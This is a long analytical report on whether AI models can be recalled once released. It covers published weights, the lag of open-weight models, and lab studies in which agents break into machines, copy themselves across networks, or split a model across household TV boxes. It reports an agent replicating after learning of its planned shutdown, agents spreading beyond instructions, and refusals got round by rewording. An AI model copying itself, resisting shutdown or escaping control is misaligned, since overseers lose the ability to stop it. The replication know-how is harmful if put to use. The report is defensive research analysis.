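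A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can replace the model for every customer, but each holder of published weights decides whether to replace their own copy. Comfy-Org keeps Stable Diffusion 1.5 available for purposes such as testing, although it describes the model as several generations out of date.

Most owners have some reason to install a Windows patch, because it protects them. A safety fix that stops a model from helping with attacks instead takes an ability away from its user, and the people most likely to misuse that ability have the strongest reason to keep the old version.

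Many people also use altered versions. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that developers had built 113,000 variants of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Correcting the original does not change these variants, because each is a separate file. Alibaba has kept the weights of its strongest new models private since September 2025, but the weights it published earlier remain in circulation.

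Nobody can say how many copies of a published model exist. Jordamøn puts downloads of Qwen from Hugging Face at over a billion by January 2026, but one person or automated system may download the same model many times, and copies passed on by torrent or portable drive are not counted. Defenders cannot use a sinkhole to estimate the number either, because a stored weights file makes no network connections.

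### Dangerous weights on unmonitored hardware

Since nobody can find all the files, governments might watch the computers that run them. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a plan in which governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and prohibit training above a set amount of computing. Barnett explains that monitoring works much better before a model exists than after its release, because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running the finished model takes only a few.

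His argument is about "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning those that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. If the weights of such a model became public and could run on a small, unmonitored cluster, he thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. He considers it very likely that the weights would fit on such a cluster. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold. A small company could afford that. Thickstun objects that the most capable models need massive data centres. That is true of training them and of serving millions of customers, but running one copy takes far less hardware.

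Barnett says monitoring might still help if a model were dangerous only when run for a very long time or on a lot of hardware, because its users might then need a large cluster that governments already watched. His plan would leave existing models in use because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

He makes a partial exception for weights that a developer has shared with only a limited group. The authorities might be able to stop these from spreading further, although verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. LLaMA was first shared this way, and its weights leaked a week later. Weights are much less likely to leak from a smaller group. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of no leak is 90% with 10 recipients, 37% with 100 and practically zero with 1,000.

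A developer that never shared a model might still be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. Training places copies on many chips and saves more along the way, and someone could have taken one before inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models. His conclusion follows if a model is as dangerous as he supposes, but it is a poor guide to models whose misuse would cause harm short of catastrophe.

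### How far open-weight models lag behind

When a new ability appears in a hosted model, defenders have some time before anyone can download a model that matches it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points. Both estimates are averages of uncertain scores, so the increase is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

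Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more for recall. In a later analysis from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

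Developers can write and distribute many patches in four to seven months, but that is too little time to patch every machine, as the slow response to Conficker showed. Small models take longer than large ones to catch up with the leading models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics processors trailed the leading models by a year or less.

### The case for publishing anyway

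Open weights can help defenders too. When Hugging Face was under attack in July 2026, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its request to analyse the break-in, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, then formed an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and security tools. It argued that defenders need systems they can inspect and run themselves, rather than depend on a single supplier.

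Delangue says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He said a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. An October 2026 Epoch AI report supports his point about speed. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

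Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will help them. It is weaker evidence that the weights must be public, because a hosted model with exceptions for verified security teams could have done the same work. But a company would then depend on the provider to grant the exception, possibly in the middle of an attack.

Another reply is that a model file does nothing until someone runs it, so the authorities can prevent much of the harm without finding every copy. They can pursue people who misuse the model and shut down the servers those people rent. This reply is strong as long as each copy needs an operator, but much weaker once somebody has used the weights to start a worm.

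A developer can release a private model's weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare, but it cannot make published weights private again. Waiting leaves defenders who need the model now without it, so the case for waiting is strongest when the model would give attackers an ability that no published model has.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is trying a compromise. In October 2026 it said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and would publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. It still outscored its predecessor, and nobody had independently verified the results. Removing the data should be harder to undo than training a model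 to refuse, because someone would have to teach the model the missing skills.

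## AI agents that copied themselves across test networks

Published weights become harder to deal with once a program can carry them to new machines by itself. Since 2024 several research groups have built self-copying systems in laboratories. Their results depend heavily on how much each group helped its agent, for example with an instruction to replicate, targets with known weaknesses, or an undefended network.

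### From copied text to copied models

The first AI worm to attract wide attention copied text rather than a model. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, according to WIRED's *Here Come the AI Worms*. They worked at Cornell Tech, the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit, according to Raconteur's *AI worms*. The worm was a passage in an email that made an AI email assistant repeat it in outgoing messages, where other assistants would read it. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024) notes that no user had to click on anything. In tests, the worm stole data from emails and sent spam.

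Morris II would be fairly easy to stop, because it does nothing until an AI assistant reads it. The assistant's operator could switch the assistant off or filter out the worm's text. The emails carrying it would stay in people's mailboxes, though, and could restart the worm if the assistant came back unrepaired. The researchers reported the weakness to Google and OpenAI, and OpenAI told WIRED that it was making its systems more resilient.

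Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether an agent could set up a separate, running copy of itself on a device it could already use. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue*, an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials in their first study, and one running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) later tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded. Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters.

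The researchers gave these agents access to the target, so the agents did not have to break in. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, an outside assessment of the first study, accepts that the agents copied themselves onto other file systems and suggests that researchers should now distinguish several kinds of self-replication. Recalling these copies would mean switching off each device, which was easy in the tests because the researchers controlled every device.

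OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded from similar tasks that their own models posed little risk of self-replication. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* credits its different result to a better harness. If that is right, a new harness can make a model more capable of copying itself without changing its weights. A developer's judgment that a model is safe to publish may therefore become wrong a year later, if somebody writes a better harness for it.

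RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, measures the parts of replication separately, so no agent had to complete them all in sequence. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That is a low bar, because a model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts will clear it. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, found that agents had trouble retaining information and making decisions together, which made it hard for copies to persist.

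*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative. It treats the second Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, and notes that neither shows an agent sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, such as having to obtain computing power and escape detection. This is a fair reading of the two studies, but both date from 2025, and experiments in May and June 2026 went considerably further.

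### Breaking into a machine and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported tests of whether an agent could break into a machine and install a working copy of itself there. In the basic test, the agent ran in one isolated environment on a server with graphics processors. A second environment held a web application in which the researchers had planted a single, simple security hole. They counted a run as successful if the new copy of the model answered a request.

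The agent had a lot of help. Its instructions were to break into a named target and make a copy of itself. The application stored login details that would let an intruder take over the whole machine, and there was no firewall or monitoring software. The agent still had to find the security flaw, work out how to exploit it, and choose how to move and install the weights, which totaled about 119 gigabytes for the largest model.

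The researchers carried out more than 1,000 runs in all. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model running the agent | Runs | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
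| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models also got better at copying themselves. GPT-5 left no working copy in 47 runs and GPT-5.1 left none in 85, while GPT-5.4 left one in 12 of 36 runs.

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months because newer models became much better at installing the software. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, but it usually failed to move the weights or get the model running. At least against easy targets, installing the software was harder than breaking in.

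Refusals lowered the overall success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it left a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. The largest Qwen model did so in 7%. But the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the task could get around them.

The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, because they ran on hosted models whose weights they could not access. Air and colleagues included them to estimate what open-weight models might soon be able to do. Anthropic or OpenAI could stop such an agent by cutting off its account, but any Qwen copies it had already installed would keep running.

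The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first target, and copies then succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. If each copy had a single attempt, about one chain in a thousand would succeed against all three targets.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three targets in a row in the run that took 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting on a machine in Canada and reaching the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene after that, though they had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next one by name. They ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

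This was a single successful run, so it doesn't show how often a whole chain succeeds. At 33% per copy, three successes in a row would happen about one time in 27. Outside a test, an agent that failed could try again. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a copy that succeeds a third of the time would make a new one every 1.5 to 3 hours on average, as long as it kept finding machines as weak as these.

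### Heavy files and easy targets

Air and colleagues accept much of Jamieson O'Reilly's "soft jelly" criticism. They write that their targets lacked defences that real systems would have, and that real web applications rarely expose login details as these targets did. Their agents also did not have to search for targets. They think finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

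They push back more on his point that defenders would notice such large transfers. They agree that detection is possible in principle, but they give several reasons why it may be difficult:

- companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start new model servers;
- the agents moved and installed the weights in different ways from run to run, so there was no single pattern to look for;
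- companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, while an agent needs an hour or less to make a copy.

The first reason is strong for AI companies and cloud providers, which own many of the machines that could run these models, but much weaker for a hospital or a law firm, where a transfer of that size should stand out. The 10-day figure covers all kinds of intrusions, many of which presumably involve far less data, so it may overstate how long an agent like this would go unnoticed.

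The need for powerful hardware also makes recall easier. Graphics processors like those used in these tests are mostly in data centres, unlike the household devices in Anthropic's later experiments. A data centre's operator can disconnect a server without waiting for the customer. The chain across three continents ran on machines from only three hosting companies, which together could have stopped every copy.

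In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. Hugging Face could block such downloads, but the agent might then find another source. Air and colleagues write that there is "no single off switch" for agents that have started replicating. That is true of copies spread among many owners, but a few companies could still remove a large share of them.

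### The Toronto worm's seven days

Each Palisade target had one weakness, and the agent attacked one target at a time. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues published a test of whether a worm could spread through a network of machines with different weaknesses. They built a virtual company network of 33 servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time releasing the worm from one machine and leaving it alone for seven days.

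On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached the seventh generation.

The paper says the worm controlled 73.8% of the network, and Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reported "nearly three-quarters". But 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified. The worm started copies of itself on 62% of the machines.

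The worm gained full control in 44% of its attempts, and the most common reason for failure was a mistake in the code it had written. It made up for these failures by trying again from other infected machines. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. Yet the worm failed to take full control of about ten machines during the whole week, which suggests that some weaknesses were much harder for this model to use than others.

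Guan and colleagues also made it easier for their worm to spread. They planted at least one weakness on every machine, installed no antivirus program or active firewall, and let every machine connect to every other. The harness included ready-made tools for copying the worm and gave the model advice to suit each situation. The model was an ordinary, unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The experiment is strong evidence that a modest model with a good harness can vary its attacks, but much weaker evidence about what would happen on a network where only a few machines are vulnerable.

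In the seven-day runs, the worm did not have to install its model on the machines it captured. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several networks at once, so they served the model from a shared pool. They tested installation separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that a worm starting with a single graphics processor might spread more slowly.

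### Stopping a worm with many ways in

As Papernot argued, no single patch would have stopped the Toronto worm. It could use flaws discovered after its model was trained. The researchers added machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and gave the worm public information about those flaws. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

A model provider also could not have stopped the worm by refusing requests, because the worm was designed to run its own model. Guan and colleagues add that a future worm could also steal access to commercial AI services, which would give it more computing power. But if it came to depend on those services, their providers would regain some control.

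Defenders would still have time to respond, because the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. It had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* also notes how long the attack took. WannaCry, by comparison, spread around the world within a day. The Toronto team expects better hardware and more efficient models to shorten the delay.

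The number of infected machines also grew at first by roughly three a day, instead of doubling at regular intervals. At that rate, a response team that could clean and repair four machines a day would reduce the number infected.

Guan and colleagues claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the others would share out its work. Nobody defended the network during the runs, so they did not test this claim. It is probably too strong, because only five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics processors, and defenders could start by isolating those. In the scenario, the worm had already captured graphics processors elsewhere, so defenders would have to block its outside connections at the same time.

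Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case and expect that dividing it, even in basic ways, would substantially limit the worm's reach, although they did not measure the effect. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, so monitoring software could detect its regular behavior, such as trying the same stolen passwords on machine after machine. They warn that an attacker could build a stealthier version.

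Trevor Horwitz's objection that real company networks are "messy" has some support in the paper, where Guan and colleagues call the density of weaknesses in their network artificial. They argue that this limits their prototype, not the kind of threat it represents. That is a reasonable answer to doubts that such a worm is possible, but Horwitz was mainly predicting that real networks would slow it down, which the experiment did not test. Outside confirmation is also limited. Guan and colleagues thank David Lie, who discussed the worm with Scientific American, for feedback on the manuscript.

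### Copying without an order to copy

The Palisade and Toronto agents spread because their makers told them to. A separate question is whether an agent would copy itself without being told to. Researchers at Fudan University describe an agent that began to replicate during an unrelated task after learning that people intended to shut it down. In another case, an agent copied itself and asked the copy to make more. These examples don't show how often agents would do this.

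In later experiments by Pan's group, which he described in 2026, agents broke into remote computers and chose to copy themselves there to gain resources, after only a little prompting. Pan does not think this proves that uncontrolled spread is about to happen. Recalling copies from other people's computers would mean getting each owner or hosting company to act.

Other evidence is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models, with access to a cluster of machines, tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

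AI developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. These changes are harder to defend because a person can launch a worm on purpose, even if no agent escapes by itself. The Palisade and Toronto experiments are directly relevant to the risk of a deliberate launch.

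### How the Toronto team kept its worm in

Guan and colleagues ran their worm only inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers run on a real one by a program called a hypervisor. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after failing to attack a machine or copy itself. It could have tampered with a safeguard inside the virtual machine in the same way. The team therefore required that containment be enforced from somewhere the agent had no access to.

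The team applied this rule in four layers, all of them outside the virtual machines:

- a filter blocks traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the researchers have specifically allowed it;
- a local store of software stands in for the internet, so the worm can install what it needs without a real connection;
- the laboratory's own servers have their remaining routes to the outside blocked;
- a cryptographic check keeps anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment.

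Another program monitors these protections and restores them if something disrupts them.

Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers checked the machines directly for infection instead of relying on the worm's logs. Anyone trying to confirm that a recall has worked would need to do the same, since an agent's own report that it has shut down is poor evidence.

Palisade was more open, publishing its test set-up and prompts and running its four-machine chain on rented servers that reached each other through public internet addresses. The prompt named the machine to attack, which helped keep the agent to its intended targets. But under the Toronto team's rule, a prompt cannot count as containment, because it works only if the agent follows it.

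The Toronto team has kept its worm's code private and has not named the model it used. It is working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to apply for access. Restricting access is sensible because an attacker with the code could probably remove the check that prevents accidental launches. The team considers its precautions sufficient for this experiment but expects more capable models to need more safeguards. It wants independent experts to review the containment of such research separately from its scientific merit, and it wants minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and kill switches.

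### Papernot's recommendations

Papernot made three short-term recommendations in his interview in The Standard. Developers should first test new models without an internet connection. An international body should set standards for how developers train and contain models. And companies should have to report security incidents, because researchers currently learn only what AI developers choose to release.

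Offline testing would make accidental escapes less likely, and it seems practical, since a store of ordinary software was enough to keep the worm working for a week in the Toronto experiment. But neither offline testing nor international standards would stop a criminal from building a worm with weights that are already public. Papernot accepts that the risk will not fall to zero, partly because people are slow to install fixes.

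Mandatory reporting would do more for recall. He argues that without information about incidents, researchers must spend time understanding a threat before they can develop countermeasures. That delay could be harmful after a release, when defenders would need to know quickly whether the copies carry their own weights, which machines run the model for the others, and whether any provider can still cut them off.

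## Anthropic's study of an AI worm on household devices

In the Toronto design, weak machines relied on a few machines with graphics processors. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied whether a worm could spread without such machines, running instead on television boxes, ovens and other household devices. On 12 October 2026 they reported that small models might be only months away from spreading this way. They had tested the main steps separately, and no model had yet completed all of them on real household devices.

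### A worm without a central server

A month earlier, Dario Amodei had warned that AI might need no more than a year to take over "the entire internet" using "a persistent botnet", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) puts his estimate at 6 to 12 months and the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, much more than the billions the Associated Press mentioned. Sceptics argued that AI models were too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power.

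Zhou and Freeman's solution is to divide the model among several devices. A language model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. A device with little memory can hold a few layers and pass its results to the next device, so a group of cheap devices can run a model that none of them could hold alone. If a worm spread in such groups, each group would have its own copy of the model. The researchers, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, say the worm would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off".

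The researchers chose household devices because they are cheap, connected to the internet and usually poorly protected. A conventional botnet called Kimwolf had already infected more than two million devices, mostly unbranded boxes that connect a television to the internet. The researchers also expect AI agents to be more willing than human attackers to put effort into taking over such devices, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026).

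The researchers ran a model on 15 television boxes without making it spread, and tested spreading on simulated devices with a different model. Some news reports merged these experiments. The Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* describes a single program that could spread through smart televisions and divide itself among 15 of them.

### A model split across 15 television boxes

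The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and connected them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together, the boxes ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of one box. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

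The group produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes.

This is good evidence that very cheap devices have enough combined memory to run a fairly capable model. But the boxes shared a local network, and Tom's Hardware points out that its short delays helped the speed considerably. Few homes have 15 of these boxes, so a worm would usually have to join boxes in different homes and pass every token through all of them over slower connections.

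### A small model on unfamiliar hardware

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could start a model server on hardware it had not seen before. A model server is a program that runs a model and answers requests from other programs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. These ranged from small developer boards and Macs to data-centre processors. The result is therefore not a success rate for household devices.

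Zhou and Freeman left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models could exploit security flaws. Air and colleagues' results partly support this choice, since installing a model was usually harder for their agents than breaking in. But in those tests the smaller Qwen models could not reliably take control of even an easy target, so a worm running on a small model could still often fail to break in.

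Copies also learned from earlier attempts. When each generation of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for the next, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Defenders might therefore face copies that work better than the one they captured and studied. But the notes are text, so investigators who captured a device could read what the worm had learned.

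The researchers let the small model consult Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.8, but this did not help because the small model could not produce useful questions, according to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026). If that holds outside the test, a worm running on a small model could not make up for its weaknesses just by stealing access to a hosted model.

### A large model that spread among simulated devices

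In the third experiment, the researchers simulated eight Android devices on a closed network in Google's cloud. They placed an agent on one device and left a maintenance connection without a password open on the others. The agent had to find another device, install a model there and continue.

GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each one. The experiment therefore showed that a large model can direct the spread of a small one, but the worm still depended on a central server, where GLM-5.2 made every decision.

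Infobae's headline claim that only Chinese models can do this today is true only of the open-weight models in the test. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the sequence. But a worm could not carry a closed model unless somebody had stolen the weights, so only the open-weight models matter for a worm that carries its own weights.

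Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices had no password protection. However, Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that Synthient researchers, who documented Kimwolf in early 2026, found that some of the cheapest boxes left the factory with the same kind of connection open. Most other devices would be harder to enter.

### Why the working model did not fit

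The models small enough to fit on the devices could not complete the sequence reliably. GLM-5.2 could complete it, but it takes up more than a terabyte, which is too large for the devices. Dividing it among boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory would take at least 250 of them, even if each box used all its memory for the model, and many cheap boxes have less memory than that.

The small models could carry out many of the steps but not the whole sequence, partly because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five steps completes all five 59% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes them 90% of the time, so a modest improvement at each step can make an unreliable replicator fairly reliable.

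Anthropic's researchers expect the gap to close as small models improve and household devices gain memory and computing power. TechRadar mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with chips designed to run small models. These devices may become better hosts than the television boxes in the experiment.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman took GLM-5.2's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index as the level a replicator needs. From past improvement, they projected that models with up to 30 billion parameters would reach that score by the end of 2026. They expect a small replicator that carries its own weights to follow soon afterwards.

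They acknowledge that the index is only a rough guide. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they operate a computer over many hours. GLM-5.2 also became the threshold because of its results in a simplified test, so a model that matches it might still fail against real devices. Infobae's writer treats the date as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right.

But a jump in ability within a few months would not be unusual. Within nine months, the Claude models in Air and colleagues' tests went from rarely leaving a working copy to doing so in most runs. Those models were much larger, but the result suggests that small models' current failures are a weak reason to dismiss the forecast.

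Chris Canal, head of the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have chosen the summer of 2027 as the time to really worry, but that Anthropic's staff probably know things about current research that he does not. His date is about half a year later than Anthropic's, which makes little difference to anyone planning defences. In November 2026 La Nouvelle Tribune still called the danger theoretical, but its article relied on the October study and not on new tests.

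### Days for each new copy

From the speeds they measured on the boxes, the researchers estimated that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a new copy, and the larger Gemma model 71 to 150 hours. At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma estimate corresponds to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per copy. A conventional worm can start running on a new machine within seconds.

The researchers also estimated that a botnet of Kimwolf's size, with two million boxes in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Their combined output would be at most roughly that of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The researchers called the estimate rough because it relied on one type of device and one past botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

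Tom's Hardware is unimpressed by so little computing power and calculates that infecting two million devices would take one agent 6,300 years, even at 28 hours each. That is right for one agent, but new copies would share the work. If every copy made another in 28 hours and none failed, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. With Gemma, growing from one group of boxes to 133,000 groups would take 17 doublings, or 50 to 106 days. Failures and a shortage of vulnerable devices would slow the spread, perhaps a great deal.

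Computing power is also a poor measure of the harm a botnet can do. In 2016 an attack using cameras and routers infected with Mirai disrupted Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Amazon, GitHub and other sites unreachable for many people in the United States and Europe. The devices only had to send traffic and did not need to be able to run an AI model. An AI worm's model would be useful mainly for breaking into new kinds of devices and recovering from defenders' changes.

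Tom's Hardware suggests that a worm could use ordinary code for routine work and its model only when something unexpected happens. Such a worm could spread much faster than one would expect from the set-up times, but defenders who captured a copy could study its fixed code, as they did with earlier worms.

### How a split model can fail

Dividing a model among devices removes the central server, but without spares, a copy running on 15 boxes stops when any one of them does. If each box independently has a 95% chance of staying connected for a day, there is a 46% chance that all 15 do. The chance that they all stay connected for three days, roughly the shortest set-up time for Gemma, is 10%. If each box's daily chance is 99% instead, the three-day figure rises to 64%.

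People unplug, move and replace their boxes, so a group would lose some even if defenders did nothing. The group might resume if the missing box came back. It could also keep spares. If two boxes held each part of the model, the chance of having every part available all day would rise from 46% to 96%. But each copy would then need 30 boxes instead of 15, so a fleet of two million could support only half as many copies.

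How a worm groups infected boxes also affects how much a single internet provider can disrupt it. If the worm groups boxes at random and one provider isolates a tenth of all infected boxes, about 79% of the groups lose at least one member. If the worm groups boxes with the same provider together to reduce delays, the same action stops only about a tenth of the groups, but it stops those completely.

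After a group is stopped, fourteen of its boxes would still hold their layers, and another group or a simple program might find a replacement for the missing one. Defenders could therefore stop most copies fairly easily but would still have to remove files from nearly every infected device. The claim that there is "no centralized point" is correct, but it does not mean that a split model is robust. A smaller model that fits on one device would be much harder to stop this way, because each copy would need only its own host.

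### Disagreement over how much the study proves

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks it is reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. She said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

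Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He thought a worm could improvise ways to hijack devices and might be hard to contain if it did not rely on a central service. Martin and Li are mostly talking about different times. The experiments don't show an immediate crisis, but Li's concern would apply as soon as a model that fits on the devices can complete the sequence.

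Joshua Saxe, who led the development of Meta's AI security work, worries that security specialists are not taking such risks seriously enough, but he compared the risks to "every other wave of cyber-attacks" in Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?*. Ariel Herbert-Voss, an early security expert at OpenAI who now runs the security company RunSybil, said that AI worms differ from earlier ones because their models can learn as they go. She wants security teams to have more resources to fix problems. The improvement from inherited notes supports her point about learning when it comes to setting up a model, but not breaking into devices.

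Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade rejected the study more firmly, calling it "nifty stunt hacking" and saying that "nothing about this is truly feasible or impactful." His dismissal goes too far, given that the Toronto worm had already spread through a test network for a week. Jonas Guan, who helped build that worm, gave a more persuasive reason for calm. He said that Anthropic's version would move very slowly and that worms behave in predictable ways, which defenders can detect and block at several layers.

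Michael Bailey accepts that AI could adapt malware to new devices, but he does not think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". He expects it to change "the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than produce new kinds of attack. Easier adaptation could still make recall much harder, because defenders shrink a botnet by closing the security holes it uses, and that works less well if an attacker can move it to another type of device with little effort.

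Several people also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see published weights as dangerous. It also filed to go public soon after the post appeared. Canal thinks it's more likely that AI companies really are worried about reckless competitors. Varun Chandrasekaran, of the University of Illinois, found the results unsurprising and in line with similar work, but noted that nobody had independently verified them. The lack of verification is a better reason for caution than the company's motives, because other researchers could check the results by repeating the experiments.

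### Quarantine, better defaults and old boxes

The countermeasures in the post are mostly familiar. Internet providers could look for unusual traffic, such as large transfers of weights or the constant exchange of data between the boxes in a split group, and quarantine the affected homes. The worm could send less data at a time to be harder to notice, but this would slow it down.

Zhou and Freeman cite evidence from Mirai, where quarantine by internet providers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when providers did not notify customers. If infections disappear at a steady rate, these figures mean removing about 17% and 9% of the remaining infections each day. A worm with one copy per device would have to double in less than about four days to outgrow quarantine, or in less than about a week to outgrow removal without notices. The researchers expect a doubling time of days,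 so quarantine could determine whether the worm grows or shrinks.

The comparison with Mirai is probably too favourable. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which helps explain why many infections disappeared without any notification, but a worm that saved its weights on the device could survive a restart. Quarantine works only where internet providers take part, and national efforts against Conficker were very uneven.

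Manufacturers could leave fewer devices vulnerable by shipping them with secure settings. The researchers want regulation to coordinate this, citing Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords. Bailey, who also favours familiar defences, says that "even misbehaving agents" will struggle against hardened devices. These measures work against both AI worms and conventional botnets.

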